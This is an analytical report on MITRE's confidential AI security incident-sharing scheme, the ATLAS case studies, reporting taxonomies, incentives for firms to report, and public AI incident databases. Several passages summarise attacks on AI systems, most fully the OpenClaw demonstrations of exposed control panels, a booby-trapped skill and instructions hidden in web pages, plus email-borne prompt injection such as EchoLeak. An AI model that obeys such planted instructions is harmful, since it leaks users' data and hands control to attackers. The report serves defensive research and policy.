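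But a FLARE-AI report would not easily replace a MITRE report. The tool accepts anonymous reports, which MITRE's form does not. It also produces JSON-LD, a format for linked data on the web, so MITRE would have to convert each report to STIX and ask for any missing information. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need such follow-up. Sending the same text to many recipients also makes it harder to keep secret. If one of them is a public database, removing the company's name from MITRE's copy does little to hide its identity.

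Security researchers tried early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the tool leads more people to report flaws or recipients to respond faster.

### A taxonomy built with practitioners

More fields help only if different people fill them in the same way. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024, since revised) proposed a set of questions for AI security incidents and tested whether different people answered them the same way. In mid-2024 they held twelve calls of 30 to 60 minutes, each with a different expert in testing AI systems, industrial security, AI governance or market oversight, and asked what a reporting scheme should contain. They compared the answers with existing databases, research on AI security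 and *model cards*, the documents in which developers describe their models. Twelve experts are few for estimating how common an opinion is, but the calls were meant to collect ideas, and usability research often uses samples of about that size.

The form has 17 questions about a vulnerability and 18 about an incident, in two linked records. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. In the ShadowRay case, for example, Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised Ray clusters (groups of connected machines). With separate records, one description of the flaw could serve all the victims, who would each have to describe it again in a single combined form, perhaps in different words. When someone found a fix, MITRE could tell every organisation whose incident was linked to that flaw.

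Bieringer and colleagues had two authors apply a draft of the questions to 16 incidents, then revised it. Three authors used the new version to tag five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used in total. If two coders choose eight tags each and six are the same, they have used ten different tags and the index is 0.6. MITRE's two encodings of ShadowRay share one technique out of 16, which gives an index of about 0.06. The index is this low mainly because the encodings use different catalogues.

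Agreement among the three authors who coded the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with an average of 0.71. Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, and it is encouraging for questions with open answers. But the coders had helped write the questions, and five incidents are too few to show how an outsider, such as a bank employee, would answer. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, where two of the three had much less experience, and about whether the same incident could happen to other AI systems. Receivers most want an answer to the second question, which may need a specialist at MITRE more than another field on the form.

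The team also had ChatGPT tag incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so the team recommended using language models to support human coders, not replace them. The team did not say which version of ChatGPT it used. Models have improved so quickly that this result is a poor guide to current ones, and MITRE would have to repeat the test before deciding whether to automate the tagging.

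In late 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, selected the taxonomy as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI security incidents. The paper is inconsistent about the standard's status, calling it established in one place and discussing in another what could follow if the taxonomy "gains acceptance". A finished standard would give MITRE a reason to align its form with it, since companies could then prepare one description of an incident for several reporting schemes.

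Bieringer and colleagues see similarities between their taxonomy and MITRE's initiative, but say that theirs covers a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures in more detail. They don't compare the two question by question, so it is unclear how much MITRE's form lacks. ShadowRay suggests that all three subjects matter. The taxonomy records both intended and actual use, and the dispute over Ray was about this difference, because Anyscale meant it for protected networks and users put it on the open internet. The supply chain questions cover a model's data, weights (the numbers it learned in training) and code, where a victim would list its version of Ray. Under security measures, the victim could report that it had a scanner, which skipped the flaw because of the dispute.

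Early reviewers found the taxonomy bureaucratic, with questions that a reporter couldn't answer or wouldn't want to answer outside the company. Bieringer and colleagues therefore let organisations use only some of the questions, and they have not settled which should be compulsory. The taxonomy defines an incident as an attack on a system's security that causes actual harm, which excludes accidents and harmless attacks such as the one on Amazon Q. That attack also involved an AI agent, and the taxonomy does not cover agents yet. In early 2026 the team was consulting another 20 experts on how to add them.

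## What has been published since 2024 and what it shows about contributions

MITRE's announcements, project pages, annual report and ATLAS releases do not give the number of incident reports, submitters, receivers or alerts. The lack of figures does not show whether the initiative has succeeded or failed. In its 9 February report on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) was still asking readers to report "ongoing incidents" on the initiative's website, which had the same address as in 2024.

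Some published numbers could be mistaken for measures of the initiative. Cybersecurity Law Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the confidential site, wrongly placing its launch in April, and then immediately credits MITRE with 32 case studies. A reader could easily take these for incidents that companies had reported. ATLAS did hold 32 case studies between late April and late September 2025, but 22 of them are older than the site. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense counts more than 50 organisations as "members and data contributors", but that number covers all its projects, including one that collects data on insider threats.

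The best remaining evidence is what MITRE has published in ATLAS. If companies' reports fed into it, they may have left traces.

### What the Secure AI project released

The 2024 release contained new case studies, four techniques and five mitigations. Colter and colleagues write that the techniques came out of research on the case studies. A case study about ChatGPT matches two of them, finding names that a language model invents and publishing something under those names. Researchers had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes recommends software packages that don't exist, so an attacker could publish malware under the invented names and wait for programmers to install it. MITRE's entry cites public research by the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security. The mitigations were general advice, such as logging access to models and keeping an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and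 datasets in a system.

For the phase that ended in April 2026, Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The ATLAS data shows that MITRE added 25 case studies between May 2025 and the end of March 2026, which is consistent with the last figure.

Cunningham and Dotter describe two improvements in speed, monthly releases and the rapid response report, both on the public side of the project. MITRE may also have sped up the confidential side, as Sundar had promised in May 2025, but it has published nothing that would show this, such as the usual time between a report and an alert.

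### Where the new case studies come from

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file. Each case study has a creation date, a type (incident or exercise) and a list of references, and incident entries also name a reporter. The counts here cover every case study created after September 2024 that appears in the July 2026 release. A case study counts as public if it cites at least one source that anyone can look up. It would count as confidential if it credited a private report, even one from an unnamed company.

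Of the 46 such case studies, 12 are incidents and 34 are exercises. Forty-five cite public sources, and none credits a confidential report. The one without references is an exercise in which the red team at iProov, a face verification company, used swapped faces to fool a phone app's identity check. MITRE names iProov in the entry, so this is not an anonymised report either.

The creation dates are imperfect. Five entries are dated 14 March 2025, including the one for ShadowRay, which Colter and colleagues had announced the previous September. Excluding all five leaves 41 case studies, 11 of them incidents, and does not change the result.

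The table lists the 12 incidents. The first date is MITRE's date for the incident, which is sometimes the day somebody published an account of it.

| Incident | Date of event | Added to ATLAS | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay attacks on Ray servers | Sep 2023 | Mar 2025 | Oligo Security |
| Stolen cloud accounts used to run language models | May 2024 | Apr 2025 | Sysdig |
| Models containing malware on Hugging Face | Feb 2025 | Apr 2025 | ReversingLabs |
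| Altered logos on phishing pages | Dec 2022 | Sep 2025 | Norton Research Group |
| ProKYC, a deepfake tool for opening fraudulent accounts | Oct 2024 | Nov 2025 | Cato Networks |
| SesameOp, a backdoor using an OpenAI interface | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Microsoft |
| Malware with instructions aimed at AI malware detectors | Jun 2025 | Dec 2025 | Check Point |
| LAMEHUG malware | Jun 2025 | Dec 2025 | CERT-UA |
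| Malicious code in the Amazon Q extension | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Amazon Web Services |
| Fake Postmark tool that copied users' emails | Sep 2025 | Mar 2026 | Koi |
| Copying of Claude's abilities by three Chinese AI companies | Feb 2026 | Mar 2026 | Anthropic |
| Bypassing of safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Dec 2024 | Jun 2026 | Microsoft |

In eight of the 12, the reporter described an attack on somebody else. Most of these reporters were security companies, which find attacks through their work and publish them partly to win customers. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft reported attacks on their own services. For example, Anthropic found about 24,000 accounts that had sent Claude some 16 million queries so that three other companies could train their own models on the answers. Companies of this size can disclose attacks without much harm to themselves, and sometimes they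 have to, as Microsoft did when it was taking the group behind the Azure attacks to court.

The phishing case is the closest to what the initiative was meant to collect. The evidence was in the logs of a commercial system that uses image classifiers to recognise fake websites. Attackers had altered companies' logos by hand, which fooled the classifier that looks for imitated brands, though other parts of the system caught the pages. An outsider could not have discovered this. In its release notes, MITRE attributed the one case study it added in September 2025 to a user submission, and the phishing case is the only entry with that date. But the entry cites a research paper from December 2022, so the incident had been public for almost three years by then.

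Anyone can propose a public case study for ATLAS, and a company that does so gets credit for it. Trend Micro announced its own submission, an exercise on exposed stores of AI software, as "both rare and highly impactful", noting that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. A hospital that reports a break-in through the confidential form gets no publicity and doesn't want any. This difference in incentives alone would fill ATLAS with security companies' demonstrations, regardless of what the confidential database contained.

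The count also misses any confidential report that prompted a case study citing only public sources. For example, a bank might tell MITRE in confidence about a fake software package, and a security company might blog about the same package a month later. If MITRE then wrote a case study that cited only the blog, nobody outside MITRE could tell that the bank's report had prompted it. The 46 entries therefore show that ATLAS can grow without confidential reports, but not that MITRE received none.

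Real incidents have been slow to reach the public catalogue. Only two of the 12 appeared within three months of the date MITRE gives for the event, and four took more than a year. A security team could use the entries to plan its defences but not to stop an attack in progress. Any early warnings the initiative gives its members must come through the confidential channel.

Confidential reports could also answer questions that the exercises leave open. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and MITRE records that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A company that later found such an email in its archives would have little reason to announce it, but could contribute valuable information by reporting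 it confidentially.

### The first rapid response report

Cunningham and Dotter don't name the subject of the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, but the report is almost certainly the one on OpenClaw from February 2026, in which MITRE describes "rapid investigations" and announces a broader series. It covers four demonstrations by security researchers between 25 January and 3 February. MITRE added them to ATLAS as case studies on 6 February and published the report on 9 February, 15 days after the first demonstration and six days after the last. For comparison, the fastest of the 12 incidents took about five weeks.

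Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, carried out the first two demonstrations. In the first, O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that outsiders could reach, some with no login. Their settings files contained keys to other services, such as Slack and Anthropic's models, and O'Reilly could also make the agents run commands. In the second, a day later, O'Reilly put a booby-trapped "skill", an add-on for the agent, in a public registry. In the third, the company DepthFirst took over a user's computer after one click on a link. In the fourth, HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that let an attacker control the agent remotely.

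MITRE's sources were O'Reilly's posts on X, the companies' blogs, OpenClaw's own pages and a public vulnerability record. In the Center's announcement, Sundar thanks the Secure AI project lead and the Center's research team but does not mention reports from members. HiddenLayer was a collaborator in 2024, but it published its OpenClaw research on its public website.

MITRE itself contributed the analysis. It mapped the four attacks to ATLAS techniques, identified seven new techniques, drew a graph of how the attacks fit together and matched most steps with defences. It listed the defences for three techniques, including breaking out of the agent's container onto the host computer, as "Still Under Investigation". Having this analysis within a week or two was useful, especially for a security team that had just discovered OpenClaw on its employees' laptops.

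In the report, MITRE judged which attacks were most likely by looking at which techniques recurred across the four demonstrations and by using the maturity of an attack "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". The demonstrations show what researchers chose to try, and criminals may prefer other attacks. Even a few confidential reports from companies whose agents had been broken into would have been better evidence.

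According to MITRE's report, the booby-trapped skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, while the case study records 16 users who ran it in the first eight hours. The report says O'Reilly exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, so the download counter was probably inflated. The count of 16 users is the better measure of the danger, and it is known only because O'Reilly's code reported back.

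The report is a poor test of how fast the confidential scheme works, because MITRE could start as soon as O'Reilly posted and had nobody's identity to protect. With a private report, MITRE would have to check the facts with the victim and remove identifying details before warning anyone.

### Who takes part and what they contribute

Ten of the 16 collaborators that MITRE named in October 2024 are also among the 16 that Cunningham and Dotter thanked in May 2026.

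| Lists | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 2024 and 2026 | AttackIQ, Booz Allen Hamilton, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Fujitsu, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Standard Chartered, Verizon Business |
| 2024 only | BlueRock, Cato Networks, Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer, Intel |
| 2026 only | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens, Sopra Steria |

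Ten organisations stayed for a second phase, which suggests that they found the project worthwhile, though possibly for the ATLAS updates and test attacks rather than for incident sharing. The six others may have left for budget reasons, and they can still submit reports. FS-ISAC's departure could matter most, because it could have passed on information from many financial firms.

An organisation on these lists may have given money, expertise or both. *Secure AI v1.0*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project page for the 2024 phase, lists funders and non-profit participants under separate headings. Supplying incident data is a further role, separate from funding both in Sundar's appeal of July 2024 and on the Center's current page.

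The expertise is easy to trace. In their account of the 2024 release, Colter and colleagues credit several members by name:

- Booz Allen Hamilton gathered material on attacks that work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In one example, researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of ChatGPT's training data.
- Standard Chartered helped identify how attackers could strip the safety training from models whose weights they can modify.
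- Verizon pointed to Pliny the Prompter, an X user who regularly posts ways around the safeguards of new models.
- Intel stressed the importance of logging access to models.

These contributions share knowledge, and most of the examples come from other people's public work. None describes an attack on the member itself, as one would expect in a blog post, since a bank would have reported an incident through the confidential form.

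The case studies added since 2024 show a similar pattern. Of the 22 organisations on at least one of the two lists, only four are named as the source of any of the 46 case studies: Microsoft (four), Cato Networks and HiddenLayer (two each), and Fujitsu (one). Of these nine, only Microsoft's account of the Azure attacks describes criminals attacking a collaborator's own service. Cato Networks and HiddenLayer are not on the 2026 list, yet MITRE added all four of their case studies between November 2025 and February 2026, so supplying public cases evidently doesn't depend on funding the project.

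None of the case studies comes from the five banks on the lists or from HCA Healthcare. The confidential scheme exists largely for organisations like these, which run AI systems but don't sell security research. Anything they have reported would be in the database that outsiders can't see.

Infosec Conferences' *Advancing MITRE ATLAS Through Collaborative R&D*, a listing for a 2026 webinar, advertises talks by three members, Fujitsu, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet, on how they apply ATLAS in their security work. The listing says members contribute real-world observations to ATLAS, but it doesn't mention the confidential reports. Companies could say they found those reports useful without revealing their contents, and a few such statements would be good evidence that the scheme works.

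### What MITRE could reveal safely

The public record is consistent with either a busy scheme or an empty database, and only MITRE and the receivers know which is closer to the truth. For example, 30 companies could each have reported two incidents, and MITRE could have sent anonymised alerts to a hundred receivers, who blocked the attackers' servers. The reports would stay in the database, the receivers would keep the alerts to themselves, and the failed attacks would make no news.

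MITRE could narrow this down by publishing a few totals once a year, without describing any incident.

| Annual figure | What it would show | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations admitted as receivers | Whether there is a community to warn | Don't name them |
| Reports received, with incidents, accidents and exercises counted separately | How much organisations use the scheme, and for what | Give small numbers as ranges |
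| Organisations that submitted a report | Whether the reports come from many sources or a few | Give small numbers as ranges |
| Alerts sent, and the median time from report to alert | Whether the scheme can warn members in time | Leave out the subjects |
| ATLAS entries that drew on confidential reports | Whether the public benefits | Give only the total |

The number of reports would mean little without the number of submitters, because one company's red team could file 40 exercises in a year.

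Even totals can reveal confidential information if MITRE publishes them too often or in too much detail. If it updated a running total every month, and the total rose from 14 to 15 just as newspapers reported an attack on a hospital operator's AI system, readers would guess who had filed the new report. If it gave totals of 15 reports overall and 14 from outside health care, readers could work out the unpublished health care figure by subtraction. Annual figures with no breakdown by sector avoid both problems.

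MITRE may also be silent because a low number could discourage organisations from joining, and a range such as "fewer than ten" would not prevent that. The number of receivers is the least risky figure to publish because it reveals nothing about who was attacked. MITRE could publish it even if it had received only a handful of reports.

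## What practitioners say about sharing AI security incidents

MITRE hasn't published the views of organisations that have used its form or chosen not to. Other researchers asked people who work on AI about attacks and how to report them, in workshops, surveys and consultations between 2022 and 2026. None of these studies focuses on the banks and hospital operators that MITRE hopes to hear from, so they are more useful for understanding why a company might not report an attack than for estimating how many don't.

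### Accounts from 2022 to 2026

In July 2022, research groups at Georgetown and Stanford universities held a workshop on attacks against AI for people from industry, academia, law and government. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, April 2023) reported the results. It found no specialised, trusted forum where organisations could share incidents under protection. Several participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, but that bureaucracy, policy and culture stood in the way. The report recommends that organisations using AI set up sharing arrangements, which could range from informal meetings to a formal body.

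This is very close to the gap MITRE later tried to fill, which is not surprising, since MITRE's Christina Liaghati co-wrote the report. The ATLAS community also began sharing incidents informally within months of the workshop. The report therefore shows what the initiative's planners had in mind, but it isn't independent evidence that companies wanted such a scheme. It also describes the period before ChatGPT, when most known attacks on AI had taken place in research settings.

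Anonymous surveys found some attacks outside the laboratory. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found cases of evasion (altering an input to fool a model) and poisoning (tampering with the training data). Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). About 15% worked in healthcare and 5% in finance and insurance. The researchers made the survey anonymous because the questions could be sensitive. They didn't send it to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it probably missed many companies that buy their AI from a supplier.

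The participants also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. Their answers centred on 50 and varied so widely that the researchers decided not to use them. This is unfortunate because a count of reported attacks means little if nobody knows how many go unnoticed.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, assembled 32 AI security incidents, some from earlier reports and some newly collected. When Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, they listed only this one as drawing on anonymous reports. It may be the nearest public equivalent to MITRE's confidential database. In their 2024 paper, Grosse and colleagues complain that published incidents leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application. Without it, readers often can't tell what the attackers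 wanted or how to prevent a similar attack. MITRE's anonymised reports may leave out the same information.

The surveys and the collection show that some practitioners will disclose an attack anonymously. But MITRE's form is long and not anonymous, so someone willing to answer a quick multiple-choice survey question that reveals little might still refuse to fill it in.

Between June and August 2025, when MITRE's form was already online, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about FLARE-AI, their reporting tool. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and one worked for MITRE. None of the organisations was a bank or a hospital operator, and most were in North America or Europe. Many of the AI researchers didn't know how to report flaws to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They were also less likely than software security experts to know about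 CERT, CISA or MITRE. The paper gives no percentages because the consultation was meant to improve a prototype.

A year later, experts still considered incident sharing a high priority for further work. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, draws on interviews, a workshop with 14 participants and ratings from seven more experts. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how hard the work is and how much others are already doing.

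The experts chose and ranked the priorities, but individual specialists wrote the analysis of each one, partly from their own knowledge, so the barriers described there are not survey findings. According to the analysis of incident sharing, antitrust, liability and contracts pose legal problems, and existing channels don't consistently collect reports of AI incidents, remove sensitive details and share the reports among competing developers. Few people understand both machine learning and cybersecurity well enough to analyse the reports. The work is also urgent, because AI systems change so fast that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months.

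The agenda's chapter on incident sharing calls for a dedicated organisation, possibly an ISAC for AI. It mentions the Frontier Model Forum, through which some leading AI companies coordinate, but not MITRE's initiative. The writers may not have known about MITRE's scheme, or they may have thought it unsuitable for the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither of MITRE's lists of collaborators.

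The most recent account, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026), combines the views of 23 experts on what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. The experts wrote the paper themselves, each contributing on their own subject, so it collects informed opinions but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Why an attacked organisation might stay silent

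Some organisations have nothing to report. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, a quarter of participants didn't let outsiders access their training data or model, send queries or see outputs. Fewer than 5% let outsiders reach both the training data and the running system, which is the access an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model and then trigger it. The researchers suggest this may help explain why so few incidents have come to light. Attackers also have easier options, and Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that they overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models. However, the Grosse survey is more than three years old, and AI agents have since given attackers new ways in, because agents may read emails or web pages that anyone can write.

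An organisation that suffered an attack might stay silent because it did not notice the attack, did not recognise it as an AI incident, did not know where to report it, or thought the downsides of reporting were too great. Confidentiality can directly help only with the last of these.

**The victim did not notice the attack.** Musser and colleagues note that detecting some attacks takes expertise in machine learning, which many security teams don't have. If an attacker poisons a bank's fraud detector so that it approves certain payments, the detector still works but makes a few more mistakes, which the bank may attribute to ordinary error. By the time someone becomes suspicious, the evidence may be gone. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.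 The text that misled the agent may also have existed only while the agent was running. A promise of secrecy doesn't help a bank that doesn't know it was attacked. Reports from other banks could teach it what to look for, but only after one of them has noticed such an attack.

**The attack was not recognised as an AI incident.** Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, an AI assistant follows them and sends out a password, and the attacker logs in with it. The security team might record a stolen password and report it through the usual channels, without mentioning the assistant. Grosse and colleagues found that many of their 32 incidents arose from a failure to follow normal good practice in security and privacy, which makes such mix-ups plausible. It can also be hard to tell whether there was an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder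 for a recognition system to identify but people also wear for ordinary reasons.

IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'* reports on a survey of 1,042 professionals by Check Point, a security company. Another 24% couldn't say whether they had experienced an incident, because they lacked visibility into their systems. But Check Point's definition includes employees using AI tools without permission and attackers using AI-generated content, for example in phishing. Neither is an attack on an AI system, so the 54% is a poor guide to how many reports MITRE could expect. Clear definitions and worked examples on the reporting form would reduce confusion about what counts as an incident more than stronger confidentiality would.

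**The channel was unknown.** The AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted are likely to report flaws, but less likely to report break-ins. A bank's security team probably knows CISA and may know MITRE through ATT&CK, but may not know about MITRE's form for AI incidents. FLARE-AI addresses this with a page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. Confidentiality may make the problem slightly worse, because MITRE can't advertise the scheme by publishing the warnings it has sent.

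**Reporting seemed too burdensome and risky.** It takes staff time and legal advice, and a company risks embarrassment or giving away trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may under-report if they fear exposing intellectual property, although their evidence comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, not AI companies. MITRE's confidentiality can help here, since a company has less to fear if competitors and journalists don't learn its name.

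But confidentiality doesn't reduce the hours it takes to fill in the form or remove the legal risks, which only a safe harbour could do. Lawsuits are one such risk. Another, Musser and colleagues note, is that US regulators could accuse a company of deception if it advertised a model as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe how someone could submit carefully designed reports and combine them with published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident.

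### Why a first report may pay and a second may not

Cost matters partly because the company that reports an incident bears it, while other companies get most of the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of 16 companies is attacked and reporting the incident costs it 10 units. Each of the other 15 gains 2 units from the warning, or 30 in total. The group is 20 units better off, but the victim is 10 units worse off, so no company will report if each considers only its own costs and benefits.

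MITRE's admission rule could change the calculation. Suppose the victim is not yet a member, its report earns it membership, and access to the other firms' reports is worth 12 units. The table shows the resulting calculation for its first and second reports.

| Report | Cost to reporter | Access gained | Net result for reporter | Gain to the 15 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no access benefit | 10 | 0 | −10 | 30 |
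| First report, with access benefit | 10 | 12 | +2 | 30 |
| Second report | 10 | 0 | −10 | 30 |

The first report is now worth submitting because it gives the firm access, which the firm already has by the time it could submit a second. The firm would therefore do best to report once and then only read others' reports.

Submitting even a first report benefits a firm only if there are enough other reports to read. If each report is worth 2 units to a reader, access is worth 12 to a firm that expects to see six reports. If the firm expects only four, access is worth 8 and the burden of joining outweighs the benefit. A new scheme therefore has the least to offer when it most needs reports, because its database is nearly empty. A firm outside the community also has to guess how many reports there are.

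MITRE could require members to report regularly to keep their access. *AI Security Priorities* suggests linking reporting requirements to the benefits of membership, as one way to stop members from relying on everyone else's reports. But a firm that had suffered no attacks would stop receiving warnings, and other firms might send in only what was easiest to report. If a firm rated the burden of writing up its own red team's test at 1, the burden of reporting a leak of customer records at 50, and the value of access at 12, it would report the test but not the leak, although the leak is probably what other firms most need to know about.

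Better confidentiality would help but wouldn't be enough on its own. If it reduced the harm to a firm from each report from 10 units to 4, the second report would still leave the firm 4 units worse off, so the firm would need to get something else in return.

One reply is that firms don't judge each report separately. They deal with one another for years, and a bank that warns others now may hope to be warned later. If a warning saved a firm 100 units, and reporting raised its chance of receiving one by ten percentage points, that alone would cover a reporting cost of 10 units. A firm might also report to improve its reputation among its peers. The ATLAS community gives this reply some support, since members were already sharing incidents before MITRE announced its admission rule. MITRE hasn't said how many did so, or how often.

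Anonymity weakens both motives, because receivers can't return a favour to, or think better of, a firm they can't identify. MITRE could publish a yearly list of contributors without linking them to particular reports. In a small community, the list could still reveal which firms had been attacked, unless it also included firms that had submitted only test exercises.

Help from MITRE would be more compatible with anonymity, because MITRE knows who sent the report and can help that firm directly. A hospital operator that couldn't work out how an attacker had manipulated its model might value an expert analysis at more than 10 units, and it would value another after the next attack. The offer of help would also encourage firms to report incidents they only partly understand, including some they hadn't recognised as attacks on AI. The studies from 2022 to 2026 don't measure how much any of these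 motives matters. MITRE could provide some evidence by publishing how many organisations have reported more than once.

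## How the initiative compares with public AI incident databases

A company can choose not to report an attack to MITRE, but the attack may still appear in the press. Editors of public incident databases can then record it without the victim's cooperation, because they work from what journalists, researchers and courts have published. They don't need to reward anyone for reporting, but they only learn of incidents that somebody has made public.

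### How the public collections gather entries

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes and had no shared record of them. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 5,866 submissions, 934 of them anonymous. Most contributors had come across an article and sent it in. The editors accept near misses, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, so the attack on Amazon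 Q could qualify. The editors file a danger that hasn't yet led to an event separately, as an "issue".

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. As of September 2025, one language model discarded events that seemed irrelevant, a larger one sorted the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and a third wrote summaries and rated severity. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. It was also developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

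The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of general-purpose AI systems, including those that testers provoked on purpose. AVID distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that recurs. Its recent sources include automated red-team tests, published CVE entries about OpenClaw and failures that companies such as Wiz reported. AVID has paused adding vulnerabilities and files everything new as a report, because practitioners haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

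MITRE is also involved in the public AI Risk Database, which is easy to confuse with the confidential initiative. Robust Intelligence (2023), an AI security company, released the database with test results for more than 170,000 publicly available models and a growing number of vulnerability reports from researchers. MITRE (2023) helped improve it and planned to host it with the ATLAS tools. A company can use the database to check a model for known weaknesses before building a product on it.

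### What the counts measure

Bieringer and colleagues give the sizes of nine collections as of July 2026. The table shows the four above and MITRE's public case studies.

| Collection | Entries | What one entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | More than 16,600 | An incident or hazard in the news |
| AI Risk Database | More than 2,000 | Probably a vulnerability report about a public model |
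| AVID | More than 1,500 | One failure, or a recurring vulnerability |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,500 | An incident, supported by one or more reports |
| ATLAS case studies | 31 | A real attack or an exercise |

The OECD figure is plausible. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, or 14,530 entries in all. At the OECD's average of 30 new entries a day, the monitor would have passed 16,600 about ten weeks later. The figure for the AI Incident Database is also plausible, since Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gave 1,600 in November. The number of ATLAS case studies is out of date, because the July 2026 release contains 46 created since September 2024 alone. Since that row is outdated, the figures for AVID and the AI Risk Database are best treated as approximate.

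Readers can easily mistake reports in the AI Incident Database for incidents. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) describes a June 2026 search that returned 6,330 reports, 403 of them about issues. The other 5,927 covered roughly 1,500 incidents, or about four reports for each. The blogger saw both totals on the site and couldn't work out why they differed.

Incidents also vary greatly in size. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the scandal, though its editors could have created one per family. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Some of these summarised wider patterns, and a language model's estimate of the total number of cases covered by the 12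 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

Adding different kinds of entry together is also a mistake. If one flaw leads to three break-ins, and newspapers publish ten articles about them, the entries add up to 14, which doesn't measure anything useful.

Producing a meaningful total takes a lot of work. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection. It removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, then merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

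Rankings of risks have a similar problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks a list of the main risks to language-model applications against 6,639 labelled "incidents", of which 6,297 came from vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC. Security flaws make up 95% of the data because programmers record them systematically, so their share is weak evidence of which problems do the most harm.

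### Differences in content and access

The table compares the public collections with the initiative. AVID and the AI Risk Database share a column because both mainly collect weaknesses.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AVID and AI Risk Database | MITRE's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mostly news articles that contributors submit | News articles that software collects | Test results and researchers' reports | Organisations that had an incident |
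| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | The trusted community |
| Share of security incidents | Probably well under half | Unknown; cyberattacks are one of 14 themes | All of the AI Risk Database, part of AVID | Unknown; accepts attacks and accidents |
| Technical detail | Usually little | Usually little | Named product or model, with evidence | Potentially the most, from the victim's own logs |
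| Checking | Human editors | Language models | Evidence or test results with the entry | MITRE can question the submitter |
| Identifiability | Companies usually named | Companies usually named | Product named, usually no victim | Known to MITRE, hidden from receivers |
| Speed | From a day to many months | A few days after the event | Can come before any attack | No published figures |
| Use for research | Free to download | Free to download | Free to download | Closed to outside researchers |

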